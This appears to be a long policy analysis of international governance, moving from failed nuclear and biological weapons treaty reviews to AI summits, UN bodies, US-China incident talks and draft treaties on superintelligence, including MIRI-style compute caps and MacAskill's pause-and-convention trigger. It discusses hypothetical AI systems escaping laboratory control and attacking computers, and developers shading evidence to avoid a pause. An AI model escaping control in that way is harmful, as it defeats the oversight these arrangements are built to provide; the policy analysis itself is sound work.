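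A failed conference also causes some harm of its own. In 2022 the parties lost the planned discussions of the nuclear powers' reports because of an unrelated dispute about a Ukrainian power station. By 2026 the nuclear powers had weakened the proposal to a single round of talks in a "private plenary", and the parties then lost that too. Rivalry explains why Russia blocked the text, but the parties lost the reporting sessions because everything depended on one document.

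Governments may be losing interest too. Diplomats from 151 states attended in 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Outcome Highlights Deficit in Disarmament Diplomacy, Divisions Between Nuclear Rivals* (2022). About 130 states sent diplomats in 2026, and only four sent a minister to deliver their opening statement. Two conferences are too few to establish a trend, and tight budgets may explain part of the fall. Elbahtimy nonetheless argues that a treaty draws strength from governments' continued investment in it, and so calls it "self-soothing" to say that a treaty can do without agreed outcomes.

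The evidence best supports the modest claim that rivalry started most of these failures, and that poor treaty health made them more likely and their consequences worse. The damage from poor treaty health builds up slowly and may go unnoticed until a crisis. The BWC went two decades without inspectors before Russia's accusations showed why parties might want them.

### Repairs proposed since May 2026

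Goodman (2026) observes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that all three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, and concludes that reviews should not focus on such issues. Chatham House agrees and cites the 1985 conference as a precedent. Cold War arsenals were then near their peak and Israel had recently bombed an Iraqi reactor, but the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to reach consensus.

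This would be easier for Zaporizhzhia than for Iran. A review conference is supposed to examine a party's suspected breach of the NPT, and one that ignored it would lose credibility with the parties that comply. It might be better to refer such cases to bodies that can decide them by vote, and have the review conference record that they have made a decision. The IAEA's board can vote, and by October 2026 the agency had reported Iran to the UN Security Council, according to a headline published alongside Arms Control Today's *Out of the Ashes* (2026). A veto can still stop the Council from acting.

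Adopting decisions separately looks more promising. Zlauvinen did this with the working group in 2022, and the American proposal of 2026 would have done the same for the reporting sessions. China's objection to splitting the package has some merit, since states accept some paragraphs only in exchange for others, but it is weak for procedural reforms that nearly everyone wants. The American proposal also came in the closing hours, when any delegation could treat it as a manoeuvre. A president could instead seek agreement in the first week to decide on such reforms separately.

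The conference's rules also allow the parties to decide matters of substance by a two-thirds vote after a 48-hour delay, but they have never adopted a final document this way. Voting for disarmament promises would achieve little without the agreement of the states that have to disarm. The parties could at least create a meeting by voting to schedule a discussion of national reports, and if a nuclear power stayed away, its absence would be visible. However, an outvoted power might stop attending altogether.

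The Netherlands and several other states proposed holding two preparatory meetings instead of three and moving the next review forward to 2030. This would save small delegations some travel. Rauf calls it an underhand attempt to rewrite the 1995 decision on reviews and to give the nuclear powers fewer occasions to answer questions. The motive is hard to prove, but the plan would reduce those occasions. The sponsors introduced it a day before the conference ended, apparently with little consultation, and it got little support.

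Other proposals depend on the five nuclear powers. Messmer wants them to agree on at least a brief statement of support for the NPT, and Chatham House wants them to revive their stalled talks on reducing nuclear risks. Both steps would require little of them, and the other parties would learn a good deal if the five could not agree on even a short statement. A statement alone would do little to restore trust, however. Kimball (2026) writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that "rhetorical support for the NPT remains strong", but the follow-through has been weak.

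Some steps don't need consensus. NTI recommends that each nuclear-armed state review its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launch. A government can do this alone and has a strong interest in doing it well. It can also publish its report on disarmament without waiting for a conference to request one, which would give delegates some facts to discuss when they next meet, in Vienna in 2028.

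For the BWC, Meyer has suggested writing the working group's report so that the 2027 conference can put parts of it into effect at once. Otherwise the parties might only start another process in 2027 and wait until the 2032 review conference to act. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives reluctant governments more reason to fight over each sentence this December, because they could no longer count on years of further talks before anything happened.

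## What international meetings have decided about AI

Governments have no widely accepted treaty comparable to the NPT for advanced AI. They have improvised their forums, and so far none has limited what developers may build.

| Forum | Who belongs | What it has produced | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023–26 | Governments and companies that the host invites | Declarations and company pledges | None |
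| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Reports on the evidence | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and other groups taking part | A discussion and a summary of it | None |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it, in Europe and beyond | A treaty on AI and human rights | Binds its parties once in force |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding signatories | A founding agreement | Concerns its members only |
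| US–China dialogue | Two governments | A promised channel for reporting incidents | None |
| Bridgetown summit, 2026 | Over 250 delegates from governments, companies and other groups | A call to action | None |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At the AI summits, the host drafts a declaration and consults the other governments. A government that dislikes the text can decline to sign it but can't block it.

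Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Participants also backed a scientific review under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*, and Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to test advanced models. The review and the institutes have probably mattered more than the declaration because their work continued after the summit.

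At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work on shared thresholds for severe risk, meaning levels of danger that would require precautions. They planned to have proposals ready by the next summit, in Paris. China did not sign their statement. Sixteen companies made a separate set of safety commitments.

The thresholds were never set. The French hosts of the February 2025 summit renamed the event the AI Action Summit and shifted its focus to investment, jobs and energy use. About sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The British government complained that the statement had too little practical detail on global governance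 and national security.

India held the fourth summit in February 2026, and this time the United States and China both signed the declaration, along with 84 other governments. According to the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), participants organised their cooperation under seven "chakras", or pillars, such as developing people's skills and widening access to the technology. *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, explains that the declaration highlighted voluntary initiatives and made no concrete commitment to regulate AI. Critics found the declaration too generic to protect anyone.

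| Summit | Countries that signed the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 | Signed | Signed |

The number of signatories tripled in a little over two years while the subject moved away from catastrophic risk. The increase in signatures may not have caused the weaker texts, since the hosts had their own priorities and the American government changed in between. But Barrett's model of treaties gives a reason to expect many signatories where signing imposes little burden, and signing in New Delhi imposed almost none. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential", according to Dawn (2026), and thought the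 most important thing was that there were any at all. The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027.

### The companies' promises in Seoul

The companies' pledges in Seoul were more specific than anything the governments signed. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, define thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it would stay below them. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't stay below them. Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty.

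METR, which evaluates AI models, counted twelve signatories with published frontier safety policies in 2025, or 60% of the total. They included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit, missed its own deadline for the final version and released it in August 2025.

Companies may also publish a framework and then fail to follow it. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish its short account of the model's safety testing until weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments on openness, which Google denied. The dispute went no further because the signatories had not appointed anyone to judge such complaints.

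The promise to stop is the hardest to check because each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. This is understandable for a company in a race, but it means that one careless developer could weaken the others' restraint, much as a single defection ends cooperation in Maggi and Morelli's model.

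Critics tend to overlook that the pledges made it seem less extreme to require developers by law to have a written policy on severe risks, since most of the leading Western ones had such a policy by 2025. California passed such a law that September, and since January 2026 the largest developers have had to publish their policies and follow them. A state legislature, rather than an international meeting, turned a voluntary promise made in Seoul into something close to a legal duty.

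### The UN's panel and its dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI by a resolution adopted without a vote. It limited the remit of both to non-military uses of AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

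The panel's main task is to write a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the panel can tell governments how strong the evidence is that a kind of AI system might escape control, but it can't tell them to ban that kind of system. It also publishes shorter briefs, and one from 22 November 2026 recommended that countries test AI systems in their own languages, according to the UN News report in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Models still perform far worse in many African and Caribbean languages, and they can be less safe in them because a safeguard that works in English may fail in a language that the developer never tested.

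The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political counterpart to the panel. Every UN member can take part, and companies, researchers and campaigners also attend. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in 2027. The co-chairs summarise the discussion, so delegates don't negotiate a text line by line. This prevents any government from blocking the summary, but it also means that governments haven't agreed to what it says.

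António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, later said that 111 of the countries in Geneva, well over half of the UN's members, had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. Some participants used the occasion to launch their own projects. For instance, states and UN agencies announced a coalition on children's rights, according to *Leaders recommit to protecting children's rights at first UN AI Summit*, a statement by 5Rights Foundation, which had campaigned for the coalition. A speaker for the UN's industrial development agency wanted the dialogue to be "more than an exchange of views", according to a UN transcript, but the dialogue's mandate allows little else.

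Neither the panel nor the dialogue can license a model, cap the computing power used to train one, inspect a laboratory or require a company to report an accident. The restriction to non-military uses is at least as serious a weakness, because it prevents the dialogue from taking up AI in nuclear command systems. The talks on autonomous weapons run separately in Geneva under the consensus rule. Even if both bodies favoured a limit, governments would need another forum to adopt it.

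### A European treaty and an organisation in Shanghai

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, produced the first international treaty on AI. Its Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Britain, the EU and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. Although this requires few ratifications, the convention was still not in force at the start of 2026.

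Parties must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must assess and reduce risks to them. But the convention has wide exceptions. It doesn't cover national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly doesn't apply to research on systems not yet in use. Parties can also choose whether to apply its duties directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" instead. A laboratory that trained a dangerous model and kept it in-house might therefore fall largely outside the treaty.

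Once the convention is in force, its COP may discuss problems, exchange information, hold public hearings, help settle disputes and recommend how to interpret the treaty. Each party must report to the COP within two years of joining. The COP can't adjust the parties' obligations by a vote, as the ozone COP can. The Committee of Ministers must approve any amendment and every party must then accept it, so a single party could block stricter obligations. The COP's recommendations might still gain some legal weight as agreed readings of the text, under the reasoning that the International Court of Justice used in its climate opinion.

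In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Twenty-nine countries signed up in July 2026, and the organisation is based in Shanghai. A permanent organisation can hire staff and keep working between meetings, which the summits could not do.

If the organisation ever tries to set limits, its voting rule will matter. Most countries have no leading developer, so they could outvote China on rules for Chinese laboratories under a simple majority, while consensus would give China a veto. Under either rule, an organisation without the United States would cover only part of the industry.

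The United States and China are also competing for partners. In November 2026 the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. China News Service reported that Mao Ning, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokeswoman, objected to "closed and exclusive" small groups of countries when asked about the agreement. According to Xinhua's Japanese service, the ministry says that the UN should have the central role, but that China will also keep talking directly to the United States.

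### What Washington and Beijing say they agreed

The talks between the United States and China involve the fewest governments and bear most directly on the leading laboratories. Officials from the two countries discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no result. In September 2026 the countries held what China's commerce ministry called the first AI dialogue under their trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. A few days later Xi Jinping visited Washington, where he and Donald Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

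Each government published its own version, and the two are nearly identical, as the side-by-side quotations in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", which would allow an earlier date than the State Council's "in November 2026". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points to a larger gap: nobody has explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

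People close to the Chinese negotiators seem to have had the same worry. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the commentary account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), which is linked to China's state broadcaster, reported them as saying that time had been very short in September and that the specific problems would have to wait for November. The account said the governments should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. It also said other countries should have a say.

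On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the purpose similarly. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails, because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

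Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the American and Chinese accounts of the meeting differ in substance. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's official account, published by Xinhua in Chinese, mentions no agreement on military AI. In it, Xi calls for better communication to guard against AI risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", and Trump suggests cooperating on farm products, energy and superintelligence.

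The two versions are compatible, since Xi's sentence about AI could cover military AI. But Bessent's description shifted during the interview from "any military decisions" to "major military actions" and a "major military operation". A drone that picks one soldier as its target makes a military decision without launching a major operation. The word "involved" is just as vague, because an officer who approves a list of a hundred targets in a minute is involved in some sense. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. On the same day, American delegates in Geneva were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons.

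Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had achieved somewhat more in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement was also non-binding and had no means of verification, but both governments included it in their published accounts, so each could quote the other's words back to it.

The two governments had held one round of the dialogue by the time of Xi's visit, and the next was due in November. A caption on an article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, published in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, still described the exchange as scheduled for that month. Neither government seems to have announced since then that it took place. The presidents expect to see each other again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes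 the disputes over advanced chips that they left unresolved.

An incident channel could be useful even without a treaty. If an AI system got out of a Chinese laboratory and began attacking American computers, Washington might take it for a deliberate attack unless Beijing sent a message explaining what had happened. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* thought the September summit had produced no major breakthrough but had set up working groups that might keep disputes from escalating. The same report mentions plans to speed up work on military crisis communications, an area where the two governments already know how to recognize a crisis.

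### The Bridgetown summit

Four days after the Shenzhen meeting, Barbados and the UN co-hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. At the General Assembly's high-level week in September, 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to the UN News preview in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). More than 250 delegates from governments, technology companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society attended the summit, according to Xinhua's Chinese report.

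The summit's participants issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which mainly asks governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in the AI capacity of poorer countries. They also proposed regional pools of the chips that AI runs on, so that every country could have some basic computing power. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, reported that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. This was apparently the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. A Finnish minister said the summit had heeded that call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

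Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, Mottley agreed and said it should be a condition of the sale. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, made a similar proposal in a video message. He argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they can sell in a country. The call has the support of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Barbados alone is too small a market to change how a laboratory behaves, but laboratories would find it hard to ignore a condition shared by the EU, India and Brazil.

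At the closing press conference, Guterres asked governments to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". It would include common approaches to testing, shared safety measures, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that can't do this alone. He wanted member states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he repeated the request to the Security Council the next day and added that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility.

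A year is a short time in this field. Experts on autonomous weapons took five years to move from discussing "possible measures" to drafting "an instrument". Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, so the next Secretary-General will have to decide how hard to push. The request has no legal effect until states act on it. The obvious next step would be a General Assembly resolution with a mandate to negotiate, and the 117 states that approved the scientific panel would be enough to pass it. They could probably agree on a voluntary framework within the year. Setting up an independent evaluator with access to unreleased models would take much longer, because the governments that host the developers would have to consent.

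### Two capitals or all of them

Some people doubt that any of these larger meetings matter, because only a few governments can order a leading laboratory to stop. Guterres said in Bridgetown that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies. The skeptics think a short agreement between Washington and Beijing would do more for safety than a declaration with 86 signatures. The record of the summits partly supports them. Companies made the most precise promises, and the governments that joined later mostly asked for access and investment, which are reasonable requests but don't restrain anyone.

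Guterres argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world. People in Barbados would suffer from a disaster that started in California or Hangzhou, but they have had almost no part in deciding how much risk to accept. He also hopes that the scientific panel will give all countries the same evidence to work from. Rebecca Finlay, who co-led the UN's discussion of safe and secure AI, is more confident about what is already available. She writes in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that the roadmap is "already in our hands".

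The claim about shared facts is weaker than the claim about legitimacy. Forty experts can assess the evidence without 193 governments taking part, and Bengio's team was doing so before the UN panel existed. But the findings could be easier to trust if many governments appointed the experts. The United States and China still need a common definition of a serious incident, and each would find it awkward to adopt the other's. Both might accept a neutral panel's definition, if the American government were willing to use the work of a body it voted against.

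The argument for dealing only with the two leaders also has a time limit, because other countries and companies learn to build what the leaders have already built. Suppose that the United States and China agreed today to stop at some level of capability, that a third country would reach that level in *L* months, and that a wider treaty takes *T* months to negotiate and bring into force. If the others begin negotiating after a delay of *s* months, the world has no rule covering the newcomer for

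*s* + *T* − *L*

months. With a lag of 12 months and a treaty that takes 36, the gap is two years even if talks start at once (0 + 36 − 12 = 24). If everyone first waits a year to see whether the two powers can agree, it grows to three. The figures are only illustrative, and the leaders might slow a follower down by withholding chips or guarding their models better. But the gap closes only if the lag is at least as long as the whole negotiation, which seems optimistic for software.

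Some smaller countries have more influence on the leading countries than the number of their laboratories suggests. A Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan produces most of those chips, and the Gulf states host large data centres. Any agreement that depends on controlling computing power would need several of these countries from the start. Most other countries could join later with little immediate loss of safety, but they would be accepting rules they had not helped write.

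The United States and China therefore have to agree first on any measure that would stop their own laboratories, and no decision made at a meeting in Bridgetown or New Delhi can replace that agreement. Meanwhile, the wider group of countries could work on testing methods, the definition of an incident and conditions for selling a model without needing the two presidents' permission.

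## Proposals for a convention on superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at all intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet. Several researchers have proposed ways for governments to decide together whether anyone should, and on what terms.

In *Idea*, a research note for the organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2026) proposes that, once experts judge that progress has passed a set point, the United States should pause its most advanced AI work for a month and host a convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) recommends a broad treaty that governments could accept quickly, with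 detailed protocols to follow.

| | MacAskill | Scher and colleagues | Cass-Beggs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who calls the meeting | The United States | The United States and China | No named host, perhaps through UN talks or the AI summits |
| What triggers it | An expert panel's decision | Nothing fixed, only enough alarm in both capitals | Nothing, as talks should start at once |
| Who decides | No stated rule, but probably the United States | The two powers, each with a veto | A COP and later a council, with no stated voting rule |
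| What binds | Treaties drafted during the month | The agreement and the two powers' later changes to it | The framework, plus each protocol a state joins |
| How it is revised | Not stated | By consensus of the two powers, with a review every three years | By new protocols and by the council |

### MacAskill's convention

William MacAskill is a philosopher who worries about an "intelligence explosion". In this scenario AI speeds up research, including research on AI itself, until technology develops many times faster than it does now. Governments might then have only months or a few years to deal with problems that would normally take decades. The plan has four steps:

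1. Someone defines in advance the threshold that marks the start of the explosion. Measures of AI ability, investment and economic growth serve as guidelines, but a panel of leading experts decides whether the world has crossed it.
2. The United States promises beforehand to stop frontier AI development for one month when the panel says so.
3. During that month it hosts a convention. Other countries may send delegates if they verifiably pause too and refrain from aggressive acts, such as stealing American models.
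4. The delegates draft a series of treaties.

Besides limits on AI, the agenda would cover new weapons, claims to resources in space, the possible rights of digital beings, and ways to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

MacAskill wants the threshold to fall within a fairly narrow period, before AI could plausibly take over and before one country is so far ahead that others can no longer pressure it, for instance by withholding essential equipment. He also wants it to come late enough for politicians to see the danger as near and for AI systems to be able to help the delegates think.

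A declared threshold would give politicians an obvious day on which to act, which a gradual speed-up does not. A month's pause is also more useful then than years earlier, when people know less about what is coming. MacAskill thinks the United States could pause for a month and stay ahead, assuming its lead is much longer than that. Pausing would also give its rivals less reason to steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack first. If the United States broke its promise to pause, AI researchers could refuse to work, provided they had agreed to do so beforehand.

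Governments could instead regulate all these matters now. MacAskill considers this the most compelling alternative, but argues that governments would understand the problems better later and that a planned convention would encourage them to start early anyway. It might have the opposite effect if everyone waits for the alarm and neglects harms that build up slowly. Governments that think an intelligence explosion unlikely may also promise a lot in advance because they don't expect to have to deliver, and for the same reason they may back out when the alarm sounds.

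Rivals might not pause. If a Chinese company is six months behind, which is roughly what Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, a month's pause by the American laboratories alone would shrink their lead by a sixth. They could bear that once, but a longer pause would be much harder to bear, and the convention would probably need one. MacAskill compares the plan to the founding of the United Nations. In San Francisco in 1945, delegates from fifty countries took two months to finish the UN Charter, starting from a draft that four great powers had prepared the year before. MacAskill expects much of the drafting to happen in advance, but his agenda includes subjects on which no draft exists.

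The convention would also resemble 1945 in how power was distributed. MacAskill says the United States wrote almost all of the Charter, and at his convention it would probably make the decisions while other countries would "provide input". He considered giving them more power but decided that this would be much less feasible. A country would therefore have to stop its own AI work to attend a meeting where it might have no vote. It could refuse to sign the resulting treaties, but by then the host might be too powerful for a refusal to matter.

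The plan is weakest after its first thirty days, when the treaties would still need ratification and the US Senate could reject them, as it did the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. MacAskill says the convention could extend the pause. It would make sense for delegates to decide on an extension first, since it needs only the agreement of the countries already pausing.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which presents the note alongside related work, calls the convention potentially feasible but says it is unclear whether enforcement and the technical details would work in practice. Forethought doesn't plan to continue this line of research.

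### Testing the trigger against 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already has a threshold similar to MacAskill's. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect that its AI capabilities are advancing twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing the research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

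During 2026 well-informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached this point. In August the company wrote in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. The evaluator METR read the private version and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July.

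METR's own estimate, published on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, took it to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

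On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that, in a document dated a day earlier, the company said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the document was about one model and the filing was about where the company's research was heading.

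A panel like MacAskill's would have faced the same evidence. It would need a rule for acting under uncertainty, and the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let *p* be the probability that the threshold has passed, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of missing a real one. The panel should sound the alarm if

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which means *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If missing the explosion and wasting a month are equally bad, the panel should wait until *p* is above 50%. An estimate centred on a doubling puts *p* at about 50%, so the panel might have split evenly in November. If missing the explosion is nine times as bad, 10% is enough, and the panel could reasonably have acted in the summer. The date of the convention could therefore shift by several months depending on this ratio, which nobody has agreed on.

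The panel would also have to decide how much of the speed-up must come from AI. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this guess that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. A strict member could say that AI had not doubled the pace of progress, while a lenient one could say that the overall pace had doubled, mainly because of AI.

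Disputes like these are manageable if the panel's members can see the data and explain their decision. But Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers. The Chinese government would be unlikely to stop its country's laboratories because of a redacted report about an American company. The panel would need access to Chinese developers too, and a company that faced a compulsory pause would have a stronger reason to report 1.97 rather than 2.

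The trigger would work better if governments settled who appoints the panel, what it may inspect, and how sure it must be while the trigger still seemed unlikely to be met soon. An alarm based on expected progress gives more time to prepare than one based on observed progress, but it is easier to dispute. One solution would be to convene the delegates when the panel expects a doubling and start the pause when it observes one.

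### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley argues that building superintelligence with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Its draft treaty has fifteen articles, and Scher and colleagues published a version in conference proceedings in July 2026. The draft sets no trigger for its restrictions, because Scher and colleagues think nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

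Scher and colleagues would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training with more than 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used, would be illegal. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Groups of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to monitored facilities.

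The limit on chips would slow anyone who tried to break the limits on training with an unmonitored cluster. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so at full speed they would take about a week to reach the level of training that needs approval and about two years to reach the level that is banned.

A fixed limit on training computation would become less effective as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, as it has historically, the limit would be 27 times too high by the first review conference, after three years. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training.

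An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. It would set the budget, approve inspections and appoint the Director-General of a technical body that would do the daily work. The Director-General could change the training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Either government could veto anything the technical body did.

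Any party could ask for a short-notice "challenge" inspection of a suspicious site, but the Council would have to approve it by consensus. China and the United States, the two most likely violators, could therefore each block inspections on their own territory. The idea of challenge inspections comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. The draft's consensus rule also conflicts with Baruch's insistence in 1946 that no violator should have a veto.

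Scher and colleagues presumably accept this because neither government would sign otherwise. Their proposal relies instead on each power watching the other with its own satellites, spies and inspectors, and on protection for whistleblowers. As a last resort, any party could take "Protective Actions", from cyberattacks to air strikes on data centres, against anyone it credibly believes is building superintelligence. The Council would review such an attack but need not approve it beforehand.

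The other parties would have very little say. An amendment would take effect for everyone as soon as the Council agreed on it. Other states could attend the review conferences, and they could suggest changes, but the Council would not have to adopt them. The Council could admit more members, and Scher and colleagues expect that powerful states would demand seats. This process would be faster than the ozone treaty's, which requires separate majorities of rich and poor countries, but it would give most of the world no protection.

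A state that dislikes an amendment could leave on twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to destroy or hand over its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and afterwards it could still face Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger options, such as remote switches that would let each power disable the other's chips.

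Scher and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the plan. The political will does not exist yet. The halt might have to last for decades, would give up useful technology and the American lead, and could help authoritarian governments by centralising AI and tracking researchers. It would also depend on AI continuing to need large numbers of specialised chips, and a small secret team using a different method might escape notice. They judged in 2025 that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that delay could make the technical situation worse.

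### A framework first, protocols later

A framework convention is a treaty that sets out goals and institutions and leaves most specific duties to later protocols. The climate convention and its later Kyoto Protocol worked this way. Cass-Beggs and colleagues, at the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, propose a framework convention for AI that would cover sharing its benefits, managing its risks and making decisions about its future. The treaty itself would create little more than a conference of the parties (COP), so that governments could agree on it quickly.

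The first protocol would deal with catastrophic risks and divide AI systems into four tiers:

- Systems with negligible global risk would face no common rules.
- Those with manageable risk would need a licence that met international standards.
- Systems with higher but still tolerable risk could exist only in one joint international laboratory.
- Anything riskier would be illegal until researchers found a way to make it safe enough.

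Under the protocol, a council would decide how much risk to tolerate, a scientific commission would estimate how much risk a system poses, and an agency would monitor compliance. Cass-Beggs and colleagues separate the first two jobs so that politicians argue about tolerable risk rather than about the evidence. For comparison, they note that nuclear plants must typically keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 a year. Scientists cannot yet estimate the danger of an AI system nearly that precisely, so nobody could check whether a system met the council's limit.

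They want a "legitimate and globally representative process" but do not say how the council would vote. The voting rule matters more than any of the tiers. If the council decided by consensus, any member could keep a system out of the prohibited tier. If it decided by majority, the United States and China might refuse to join the protocol.

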